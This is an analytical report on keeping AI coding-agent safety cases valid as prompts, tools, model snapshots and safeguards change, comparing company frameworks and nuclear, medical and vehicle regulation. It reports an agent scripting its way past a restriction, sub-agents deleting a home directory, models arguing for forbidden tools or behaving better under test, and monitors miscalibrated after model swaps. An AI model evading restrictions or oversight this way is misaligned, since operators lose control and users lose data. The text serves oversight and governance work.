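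Ordinary software should enforce the limits wherever it can. If the developer relies on the agent to notice when it has exceeded them, the agent's judgement becomes another safeguard that needs testing. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends leaving a forbidden tool out of the list the model receives, because a model that can see a dangerous tool may argue for using it or look for gaps in the permission rules. This works only if the remaining tools can't do the same thing. For example, removing the file editor doesn't stop the coding agent from changing files if it can still do so from the command line.

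*Agentao* (2026) describes a system for running agents under set policies. It recommends that software "fail closed" when its rules don't clearly cover a case, meaning that the software blocks an action if it is unclear whether the agent has authority to take it.

#### Objections to envelopes

Limits make a product less useful. The customer in the earlier example wanted its agent to read web pages, but the tool for this would have fallen outside the envelope, as would the customer's edited prompt and newer snapshot. Developers will face pressure to widen the limits. The developer could allow "any reputable web tool" in one line of the table, but would then need evidence covering every such tool.

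A self-driving car can be limited to dry motorways, but general-purpose AI has no natural equivalent of that limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists 52 possible uses in nine areas of finance alone, and calls the list preliminary. A developer could write a separate envelope of permitted operating conditions for each use, but a single envelope for all of them might be too vague for anyone to check.

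Enforced limits on an agent can also fail. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, reports that one agent in a production system spent nearly an hour trying to get around a restriction on broadcasting messages. It wrote a series of scripts, found a vulnerability and got past the restriction. The developer therefore has to test whether the limits hold against an agent that is trying to break them.

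Despite these problems, an envelope is the most practical basis for a control argument about a product that customers can adjust. It lets customers make some choices without a new assessment and gives the developer definite limits to enforce.

### When a system prompt is a safeguard

How to treat a system prompt depends on its role in the safety case. An instruction is a safeguard if deleting it would leave any claim in the safety case without support, and an ordinary setting otherwise.

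An inability argument normally doesn't depend on how the developer words the product's system prompt, because the testers have already assumed that an attacker will write the most effective prompt possible. A customer can rewrite the system prompt freely as long as the capability bound holds.

A control argument may depend on particular sentences in the prompt. Suppose the coding agent's prompt tells it to ask before deleting a database, and the developer argues that customers will stop harmful deletions when asked. The instruction is then a safeguard, and the developer has to show that every deployed configuration includes it, that customers can't override it, and that the agent follows it often enough, including late in a long session. An instruction to write code comments in French would usually be an ordinary setting.

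Some instructions support a safeguard even though they seem unrelated to safety. The coding agent's original safety case claimed that the monitor would catch harmful actions in time for staff to stop them. It didn't mention that the agent regularly paused to ask for confirmation, which gave staff more time to respond to an alert. The customer who edited the prompt to reduce those pauses may have thought the edit changed only how the agent interacted with users, but it also reduced the time staff had to stop harmful actions.

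A prompt alone is a poor safeguard where the possible harm is severe. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* concludes that prompt instructions can guide an agent but "do not provide reliable enforcement". In one incident it reports, an agent created several thousand sub-agents, which filled their contexts (the text a model can take into account at one time), lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. Even a perfectly worded system prompt, documented in full, might not have prevented this.

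The study recommends enforcing high-risk limits outside the prompt, by intercepting tool calls, giving agents only the access they need, using sandboxes and requiring a person's approval. For the coding agent, software could hold every request to delete a database until someone approved it. The instruction to ask first would still be useful, because it would keep the agent from making requests that the software would hold. But the safety case would rest on the approval step, so the protection would remain even if a customer deleted the instruction.

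Even an ordinary setting can change how an agent behaves, so the developer can't leave it out of the tests. Under the envelope in the table, customers can choose only from four assessed prompts. To let customers write their own, the developer could keep its safety instructions in a block they can't edit and give them a separate space for other text. It would then have to test the safeguards against a varied sample of customer prompts, including some written to weaken those safeguards. The *Code of Practice* requires signatories to give the AI Office the system prompt as part of their description of how they intend the model to operate. The AI Office can then review the developer's wording, but a customer's additions could still change what the agent does.

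## How fixed hardware differs from frequently changed models

The coding agent's operating envelope allows three assessed snapshots. When the developer trains a fourth, it has to decide how much of its old evidence still applies. In some ways, though, a model is easier to keep in line with its safety case than a nuclear plant's diesel generator, even though the generator's design can stay the same for decades.

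### Hardware wears out, but model files don't

A generator's seals harden and its bearings wear, so a machine that passed a test in January is slightly different by June. Two generators built from the same drawings also differ a little from the start. Mechanics replace parts, sometimes with a newer design because the supplier no longer makes the old one. A plant therefore has to keep testing its generators even when nobody has deliberately changed anything.

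A model snapshot's weights stay the same until someone replaces the file. The developer can copy them exactly onto thousands of servers and run thousands of automated tests overnight. If a new snapshot causes problems, the developer can switch users back to the previous one within minutes, faster than an airline can swap an engine.

Exact copies share every flaw. If an unusual request makes one copy of the coding agent delete a folder, it will probably make the others do the same. When one of a nuclear plant's generators fails, staff have to check whether the other has the same fault, but if the generators were copies of a snapshot, staff could assume that it does.

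A snapshot's safety can also decline while its weights stay the same, because attackers publish new jailbreaks and the websites an agent reads change.

| | Diesel generator | Model snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nobody intended | Wear and corrosion | None in the weights, but attacks and outside services change |
| Differences between copies | Small | None in the weights |
| Deliberate changes | Usually one part at a time | A new snapshot can change any behaviour |
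| Testing | Staff start one machine at a time | Many automated runs at once |
| Undoing a change | Refit the old part, if one exists | Load the old file |

### How a safety record builds up

A plant that tests a generator by starting it once a month gets only 12 test starts a year. But 100 generators of the same design, tested equally often, make 1,200 starts a year, or 3,000 in two and a half years. Engineers can combine these records because the machines are so similar, and most of the record stays relevant after a generator gets a new seal.

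A long record can still mislead people, as the Nimrod's decades of flying did.

A popular AI product might handle more sessions in a day than those generators make starts in a century. A snapshot therefore builds up a record very quickly, but its replacement starts with none. The developer has to show that the two snapshots are alike before it can count the old one's record as evidence for the new one.

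Deployed AI models change often. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites a risk report that Anthropic published on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, as well as a system card and a new risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April. At that pace, a developer would introduce about a dozen models in 24 months, the longest a US nuclear operator may wait before reporting changes it made without prior approval. Prompts and scaffolds can change even more often because editing them requires no training.

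### Why a change to a model is hard to contain

Engineers who replace a cooling pump can trace its pipes and cables to find out what depends on it. Even with a physical layout to work from, engineers sometimes get this wrong, as Boeing's assessment of MCAS showed.

A neural network has no equivalent layout. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers on a set of examples, but many of those weights also affect its answers to unrelated requests. If engineers train the coding agent to finish tasks without interrupting the user, they might also make it less likely to ask before deleting a database. The training does nothing to preserve the habit of asking before a deletion unless the engineers include examples of it or penalise changes to it.

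Tests can reveal such a side effect only if someone thought to test for it. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though sycophancy is a well-known failing, and an unfamiliar failure would be harder to catch.

### A monitor that still fits the old model

A new model snapshot can also make an unchanged safeguard less effective. Carlucci and colleagues studied this problem in AI coding agents that developers use internally. They used public documents to describe a typical frontier AI company and applied three hazard-analysis methods from older industries.

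One of these, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to look for accidents that could happen even when nothing has broken. The analyst divides the work into functions and asks how ordinary variation in one could affect the others. Carlucci and colleagues used six functions: a person assigns a task, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks accept or reject it, a monitor examines the session, and the other two functions provide the computers and set the policies.

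The method normally assumes that technology varies little compared with people. The researchers had to drop that assumption for AI agents.

One reported finding is a "model swap discontinuity". When the company upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitor stays calibrated to the previous model until someone recalibrates it.

Suppose the coding agent's monitor gives every action a suspicion score, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a set level. With the old snapshot, 1% of 10,000 harmless actions a day pass that level, and staff can read all 100 alerts. The new snapshot writes longer commands, which score higher, so 4% pass. Staff now get 400 alerts a day and have time to read only a quarter of them. The new snapshot's harmful actions could also score too low because they no longer resemble the ones in the trials.

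According to Carlucci and colleagues, the company should detect any mismatch between a model's abilities and its safeguards, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For example, the coding agent's developer could give the new snapshot read-only access to files until the monitor trials have been repeated.

#### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring an old model snapshot doesn't reverse what the new one has already done. The monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic examine internal coding sessions after they end, so either company may accept the code before anyone sees a warning. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports a delay of about 30 minutes at OpenAI, which monitors around 99.9% of this traffic. At Anthropic, automated filtering comes first, and people then read roughly 30 session summaries a week.

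Code from a withdrawn model can also affect its successors. Agents read the existing codebase for context, and reviewers use its tests to judge new work. If an agent tends to miss a certain kind of error, the tests it wrote may miss it too, and those tests remain in use after the company replaces the agent.

Someone also has to order the rollback. Carlucci and colleagues found that published company frameworks name a role that can expand a deployment but none that can reduce it, though they note that such a role may exist undisclosed.

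#### Controls that loosen gradually

Model weights don't wear out, but the controls around them can weaken. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the system prompt unchanged after a model upgrade. Meanwhile, the agent produces more code for the same number of reviewers. Carlucci and colleagues point out that each decision may be reasonable, but the same pressures cause all of them, so the safeguards tend to weaken together. A developer that retests only when it changes the model could miss this weakening.

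The analysis shows how these problems could arise, but not how often they do. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, used language models to suggest some of the candidate hazards, and say that other analysts might have identified different ones. The functional method also assumes that the agent isn't deliberately evading its controls. But a developer can easily check for the mismatch between monitor and model by running the same monitor trials on both snapshots and comparing the results.

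### The cost of retesting every release

To show that a new release of the coding agent causes serious damage in fewer than one run in 1,000, the developer again needs about 3,000 failure-free runs. That number comes from the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs when the true failure rate is *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, a release that fails exactly once in 1,000 runs must have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

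0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If the developer issues two releases a week, counting changes to the prompt and scaffold as well as new snapshots, it needs:

2 × 52 × 3,000 = 312,000 runs a year

Automated tests on this scale are feasible, since 18 agents working around the clock could complete them if each run takes half an hour. But these tests would cover only one configuration per release. The envelope's four prompts and three levels of reasoning effort make 12 configurations, which raises the total to about 3.7 million runs a year. Lowering the acceptable failure rate to one in 100,000 would multiply that total by 100.

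Tests that need a person are much harder to repeat. If a red-teamer spent half an hour on each of the original 312,000 runs, the developer would need about 90 people working full time.

A rule that permits no failures also rejects many good releases. A release with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, ten times safer than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. A developer with 104 such releases a year would reject about 27 of them. It would then be tempted to run the test again, but allowing a second attempt raises the chance that a release at the one-in-1,000 limit will pass from 5% to almost 10%.

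The developer can instead decide in advance to do about 4,750 runs and allow one failure. This supports the same claim and reduces the chance of rejecting the safer release to about 8%.

### What the independence assumption hides

The calculation treats the 3,000 runs as independent samples of the work the agent will do for customers. A developer is more likely to write 300 tasks and run each one ten times. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, ten runs provide no more information than one. The developer then has only 300 independent results, which support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, ten times the limit it wanted to claim.

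Real agents are less consistent than that, so the repeated runs provide some extra information. The developer can estimate how much by checking how often runs of the same task agree.

A fault in the scoring can affect every run as well. If the automated grader misses half of the serious failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit no lower than 0.2% on the rate of serious failures. The tasks may also be unrepresentative. Runs on small websites reveal little about how the agent would handle a bank's database, and an attacker will look for the rare request that makes the agent fail. A model that can recognise a test might behave better in tests than in deployment.

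When releases are frequent and engineers see the same tasks fail every week, they will adjust the agent until it passes them, and the results will gradually become less informative about the agent's other behavior. The developer therefore needs a supply of tasks that its engineers haven't seen.

### When a developer can reuse earlier evidence

Evidence about an unchanged part is safest to reuse when it doesn't depend on a part that has changed. If tests showed that the sandbox blocks all ordinary internet traffic, it should still do so when the traffic comes from a new model snapshot. But trials in which the old snapshot failed to break out of the sandbox don't show that a more capable one would fail too.

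Capability tests can sometimes cover a model's successor if they left a large enough margin. DeepMind assumed this when it expected its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold for successors within four months. Evidence about the monitor is harder to reuse, because it depends on how the agent behaves. After a rollback, the old evidence applies again only if the prompt, tools and monitor also match those in the original tests.

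In less clear cases, a developer could give old runs partial credit. If *w* is the weight of an old run compared with a new one, the requirement becomes:

new runs + *w* × old runs ≥ 3,000

If the developer had 3,000 failure-free runs on the old snapshot and gave them a weight of 0.5, it would need only 1,500 new ones. By themselves, the new runs would support a failure rate below 0.2%. The rest of the claim would depend on the assumption that the two snapshots fail in similar ways.

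The developer therefore has to justify the weight it gives to results from earlier snapshots, perhaps by checking how well each snapshot's results predicted the next one's. That weight should also shrink with every release. If it halves each time, runs from two snapshots ago count a quarter as much as runs on the current one. Otherwise, a developer could make many small changes and never notice that the current agent had little in common with the one it originally tested.

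### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

Regulators of medical devices and vehicles also oversee software that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device seek approval for future changes along with the device. The maker files a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025):

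- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The maker can then carry out the modifications described in the plan without a new application for each one. This option is available in all three of the FDA's main approval routes. *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, by the US law firm Foley & Lardner, describes these modifications as preapproved; significant ones would otherwise need separate authorisation.

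To see how the three parts fit together, suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining every six months on scans from additional hospitals. Each new version would have to find at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of training, and raise no more false alarms than the old one. The impact assessment might consider whether the new scans could make the software worse at reading images from older machines.

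If the company wanted the software to detect brain tumours as well, the plan wouldn't cover the change. The company would have to follow the ordinary rules and might need a new application. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the FDA's guidance also sets out when a modification still requires a new application and what labelling and quality-system duties apply.

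The plan saves the regulator from reviewing every update, but the maker still has to test each one. It works only if the maker can describe the change before making it and choose a test that would reveal a dangerous version.

### Vehicles: a number for the approved software

Vehicle regulators start with the company's procedures. UN Regulation 156 took effect in January 2021 and applies to cars, lorries and several other kinds of vehicle whose software can be updated. The EU's official journal published the text in Spanish as *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2021).

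#### What the maker files

The maker first applies for a certificate covering its software update management system, the set of procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. It submits a signed declaration and documents describing the system. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) describes the assessment as an audit that includes interviews.

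The maker also needs type approval, which is official approval of a vehicle design. To get it, the maker submits a description of the design and a sample vehicle, and the authority runs tests to check that the maker has put its documented measures into practice.

#### What may change

Before each update, the vehicle maker must work out and record whether the update will affect an approved system or change any value used in the approval. The maker must also consider whether the update adds or enables a function that was absent when the authority approved the vehicle, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. It must identify other systems that depend on the updated one and check the update against the last known hardware and software of the vehicles that will receive it.

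If an update to a car's music player affects nothing that the authority approved, the maker can release it based on its own assessment. An update that changes how the steering behaves may require an extension of the approval or a new one. The maker must record whether it sought approval for each update, so that an inspector can later question a decision not to seek it.

#### What the number identifies

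The regulation uses an RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For example, RX79SWIN identifies the software relevant to Regulation 79 on steering, according to *UN R156*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

The maker must assign a new RXSWIN when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. Smaller changes can leave the number the same, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may have slightly different steering software. To identify the exact versions, the maker keeps a register for each RXSWIN that lists all the relevant software before and after every update, along with data such as checksums, which reveal whether a file has changed.

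If an update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly and then makes the vehicle drive badly.

In November 2025, the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules adopted a series of amendments to the regulation. By May 2026, officials were considering a proposal to let makers seek separate approvals for the software in new vehicles and in vehicles already on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Cars of the same model can contain different software depending on when they left the factory, and a single approval doesn't describe both versions well.

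### What carries over to general-purpose models

A predetermined plan could work for limited changes to an AI product. The coding agent's developer might get advance approval to adjust the monitor's alert level, provided that the monitor still caught at least 95% of harmful actions in a fixed set of trials. It could also get advance approval for bug fixes to the file-search tool. Buhl and colleagues similarly propose specifying in advance which changes a safety case covers.

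A new snapshot is harder to cover. The stroke software has one job, so a set of brain scans can test most of what matters about it. A change to a general-purpose model can be described just as briefly, as in "retrain the model on more data," but no comparable test covers everything customers might ask the model to do. A plan might still be reasonable for a new snapshot that works only in a sandbox, with a few tools and a person reviewing its changes. The plan would have to require both the sandbox and the reviewer, because it would rely heavily on them.

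Most of the record-keeping in Regulation 156 would transfer easily to AI. An AI developer could keep a register of its snapshots, prompts, tools and monitor versions, and check what depends on each part before changing it. Asking whether old test results still cover the modified product is as useful for an AI agent as for a car.

Vehicle makers give steering and other approved systems separate identifiers, which saves work because they can often update one system and leave the others alone. A developer could also give each claim in its safety case its own identifier. A new network filter would affect the identifier for the claim that the agent can't reach outside systems, and a new alert level would affect the one for monitoring. But a new snapshot could affect every claim that depends on the agent's behaviour, so the developer would have to reconsider most of them at once.

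Regulation 156 also relies on other regulations to define good steering or braking. A general-purpose AI developer could follow the regulation's update procedure perfectly and still have no agreed standard for deciding whether a new snapshot was safe enough.

Both regimes place responsibility on a manufacturer that controls the updates. The coding agent's developer could include its own new snapshot in a plan or register, but the customer edited the system prompt and an outside company runs the web tool. The developer would need to restrict changes to the prompt and the tool or require the other parties to report them.

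## Which changes require a new safety review

The coding agent's developer has to decide which changes it can release on its existing evidence and which need another review. Three changes have come up so far: a customer's edit to the system prompt, an outside company's web tool and a newer snapshot. For a fourth, suppose the agent has a classifier that blocks requests to write malware, and staff switch it off for one customer, a security company, because it keeps rejecting that company's ordinary work.

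Company policies and laws on frontier AI contain triggers, which are rules for when a developer must reassess a system. METR found that company policies commonly specify when and how often to evaluate a model, including after deployment. Some triggers depend on changes to the model, some on changes to the conditions in which it runs, and some only on the date.

### Changes to the conditions of deployment

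Section 3.2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a new safety review for any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report describes how a deployment could lead to severe harm, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. Test results go into a separate Capabilities Report.

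Under OpenAI's rule, the systems that need a review include every frontier model that the company plans to release externally and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff use it. The rule also covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable", such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features.

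A new tool can therefore require a review even if the weights stay the same. The web tool would probably count as a significant new feature, because it ends the isolation that the coding agent's safety case relied on. A new scaffold could count for similar reasons. OpenAI doesn't mention system prompts or safeguard settings here, but its examples are not a complete list. If the Safeguards Report relied on the malware classifier, it would no longer apply to a customer who had the classifier switched off.

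Tools can also affect whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model", and OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met it "with the right tools and access". OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing with the best scaffolds available. An ordinary tool should then add little to what the tests measured, but a tool that supplies an ability missing from the tests could add a lot.

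The rule is harder to apply to small updates. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A developer usually has to run tests to discover such an increase, so it may have to test an update before it knows whether the rule applies.

According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This exception doesn't cover versions of a model that has crossed the threshold, such as Astra.

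When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides. The group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, but in September the company was still applying the April 2025 version.

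### Changes that undermine the original justification

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records its reasons for accepting a model's risk, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

The coding agent's developer could write such conditions in a form that engineers can check:

- the agent gains any route to the internet;
- an edited prompt makes it pause less often for confirmation;
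- the monitor catches less than 95% of harmful actions in its weekly test;
- the developer loads a snapshot it has not assessed.

An engineer could check a proposed change against this list without having to judge whether the change is "significant", but the list would contain only problems that somebody foresaw.

For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI also has to keep a Model Report documenting its risk assessment and safeguards. It updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and uses or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. Such integrations can include a tool or scaffold in one of OpenAI's own products. A prompt edit or a disabled classifier would require an update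 only if it gave OpenAI reasonable grounds to believe that the basis had been materially undermined.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which this rule implements, lists broader examples, including giving a model more tools, letting it use more computing power when it runs, and integrating it into AI systems, whether or not the developer owns them. The code is also stricter about timing. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

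#### Small changes that add up

A developer that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual change. Suppose it requires a review when a capability test score rises by 10 points or more, and five updates in a row each add three points. None of them would trigger a review, although the fifth version scores 15 points more than the last one assessed. If the developer instead compared every update with the last assessed version, the fourth would trigger a review.

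OpenAI checks its most capable models every six months using this second comparison. It doesn't consider a Model Report update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update. It also makes exceptions if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The exception for unchanged capabilities would cover a model with the same abilities but a weaker classifier, even though the product had become less safe. The general test of whether the justification has been materially undermined would still apply, but only if someone at OpenAI noticed the change.

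OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk has materially changed. These quick tests can show whether a full assessment is necessary without running one. However, OpenAI says only that it may run them "from time to time".

### New models, new stages and fixed dates

Anthropic relies mainly on periodic Risk Reports. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires these reports to explain how the models' capabilities, the possible threats and the company's safeguards relate to one another, and to estimate the overall risk. In the first report, Anthropic assessed its AI systems in light of both their capabilities and the protections in place.

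*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the policy's February 2026 version, under which Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a new model between reports, it compares that model with the last report. If it realises that a model used only inside the company needs such a comparison, it has 30 days to make one.

All of these early comparisons concern a new model. In May, Anthropic revised its approach to updates between reports, which the policy's version history describes as updates about "the risks of individual models" (Anthropic, 2026). The events that thezvi lists don't include giving an existing model a new web tool or editing its prompt, so such a change might wait months for the next report.

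Anthropic promises a minimum strength for some safeguards. To prevent people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, it commits to keeping classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it first introduced for this purpose. It can change how they work as long as the protection is no weaker. Switching them off for everyone would therefore break the promise, whether or not it triggered a new report. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so a vetted laboratory might legitimately work without some of the classifiers. The promise would not cover the coding agent's malware classifier because it deals with a different risk.

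According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds given that other companies' models already exist. An independent reviewer is required if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. A new tool or prompt would not by itself meet either condition.

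Thezvi objects that three to six months is a long time when Anthropic releases a model about every two months. Thezvi also objects that the policy sets no requirement a model must meet before deployment. The comparison at each release reduces the first problem for new models, but not for changes to the software around an existing model.

#### Moving from one stage to the next

As a model moves from research to use by staff to public release, OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage".

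Here, a change in who uses the model and what it can reach triggers a new review. This makes sense because a model that was safe in a sealed sandbox may be dangerous on an employee's computer. But access can also grow within a stage. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and the company's own infrastructure. If staff added these one at a time, either the review would have had to consider all of them in advance or each addition would need its own check. The Preparedness Framework's rule on deployment conditions could require that check if the addition were significant enough.

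#### Margins between scheduled tests

Google DeepMind uses a safety margin to cover models it builds between rounds of testing. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework set "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level of capability. A model should reach the alert threshold in one round of tests before a later model can reach the dangerous level. The company's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar assumption about the model's immediate successors.

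The faster models improve, the wider the margin between the alert threshold and the dangerous level needs to be. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 60, the alert threshold is 45, and the latest model scores 44. If scores rise by three points a month, a model built four months later will score 56, still below the dangerous level. If they rise by five points a month, it will score 64, passing the dangerous level before anyone has raised an alert.

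Such a margin can also cover a new tool or scaffold if the tests used comparable ones. It can't cover a disabled classifier, because the classifier affects how much harm gets through, not what the model can do. DeepMind also tests its models' behaviour. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes automated safety tests of Gemini and red-teaming by specialists.

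### What the law counts as a modification

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. The code of practice helps developers comply with the rules on models. For high-risk systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 uses the term "substantial modification".

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it happens after the system goes on the market, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Similarly, the maker of a medical device can update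 its software under an approved plan.

This definition covers the whole system, so a change to a tool, scaffold, system prompt or safeguard setting can count, as can a change to the model. But it applies only to high-risk systems. The coding agent probably isn't one when it writes software for an online shop. It could become one if a customer used it to rank job applications.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report.

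OpenAI's framework for this purpose, the Frontier Governance Framework, does not contain the phrase "substantially modified", and its rule on updating Model Reports applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. Its triggers for lighter-touch evaluations determine when OpenAI may run more tests, so a reader in California cannot use them to determine when a modified model needs a transparency report.

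SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A new snapshot might be a substantially modified version, but adding a web tool or editing a prompt does not change the trained model, so on the most natural reading neither would require a new report. A regulator might still argue that a model with new tools is a modified version if the tools let it do much more. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the Act will affect AI governance elsewhere.

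Large developers in California must also comply with their own published frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to use a particular classifier, switching that classifier off could break the law even if the model had not changed.

New York amended its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The act also focuses on frontier models and their developers, so the same doubt about tools and prompts probably applies to it.

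SB 53 requires a report but not permission, unlike section 50.59 of the US nuclear rules. A developer in California can publish its report on the day it deploys the modified model.

### When a business customer adds the tool

OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian Act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the EU code of practice. Both companies keep these duties if a business customer connects an OpenAI model to a web tool, but they may not know that the tool exists. A tool in the customer's own software falls outside the Frontier Governance Framework's example of integrations into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI might still have to update its Model Report if it learned that customers' tools had materially increased the risk.

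Under the AI Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes over the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A customer that used the coding agent to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for a system built mostly by another company.

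It is much harder for a customer to become responsible for the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens if the customer modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adding a tool or editing a prompt uses no training computation, so the customer could greatly change the agent's behaviour, as the experiments with tools and prompts showed, without getting any closer to that limit.

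SB 53 places its duties on companies that train frontier models, so a customer that only adds a tool has none of them.

The company that runs the web tool has even less responsibility. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers of tools and components that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs. The coding agent's developer would have to negotiate a similar agreement itself. It would want notice before the supplier changed what the tool could do, such as letting it fill in forms as well as read pages.

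An online shop that adds a web tool to its coding agent probably has no legal duty to review the tool. The model's developer may have one if the tool materially changes the model's risk, but it would first have to find out that the shop had added the tool.

### The four changes under each rule

The table applies the rules to the coding agent as if it were built on a frontier model that the rules cover. The AI Act row assumes a customer uses the agent for a high-risk purpose, and the Anthropic row follows thezvi's description. "Unclear" means the wording doesn't settle the question. The table omits Google DeepMind because its approach depends mainly on its testing schedule.

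| Rule | Prompt edit | New web tool | New snapshot | Disabled malware classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Unclear; only if an existing report no longer applies | Probably, as a significant new feature | Yes for a new frontier model; for a small update, only if capability rises unexpectedly | Yes, if the Safeguards Report relies on it |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Unclear; only if it materially undermines the justification | Yes in OpenAI's own systems, if risk rises materially; unclear in a customer's | Yes, if capabilities change materially | Unclear; only if it materially undermines the justification |
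| Anthropic's policy | Not a listed trigger | Not a listed trigger | Yes, a comparison with the last Risk Report | Not a listed trigger |
| EU AI Act, high-risk use | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same test | Same test | Same test |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear; probably not | Unclear; probably not | Yes, if new or "substantially modified" | Unclear; may breach the developer's own framework |
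| New York's RAISE Act | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |

A new model snapshot is the change most likely to require a safety review, and an edit to the system prompt is the least likely. Yet in experiments, system prompt edits had some of the clearest effects on safety.

### The case for broad triggers

Requiring a new safety review only when the model changes would miss other changes that affect its behaviour. Cartagena and Teixeira's safety reminder and one of Lee and colleagues' chemistry scaffolds each changed GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply without changing its weights. Under such a rule, an engineer could delete a reminder like this and lose much of its benefit without triggering a review.

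Broad triggers also leave less to the judgement of people who want to release the change. If a rule covers only "significant" or "material" changes, the developer has to estimate the effect of its own work, often before any testing. Boeing's staff knew they had made MCAS more powerful, but the engineers reviewing its safety assessment did not. A rule that sent every change to those reviewers would have given them the chance to ask about this one.

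Small changes can also matter in combination. The customer's prompt edit gave staff less time to respond to alerts, and the web tool gave the agent more ways to cause harm. A reviewer who saw only one of these changes might reasonably approve it. With a broad trigger for review, the developer would at least have a record of both and could consider them together.

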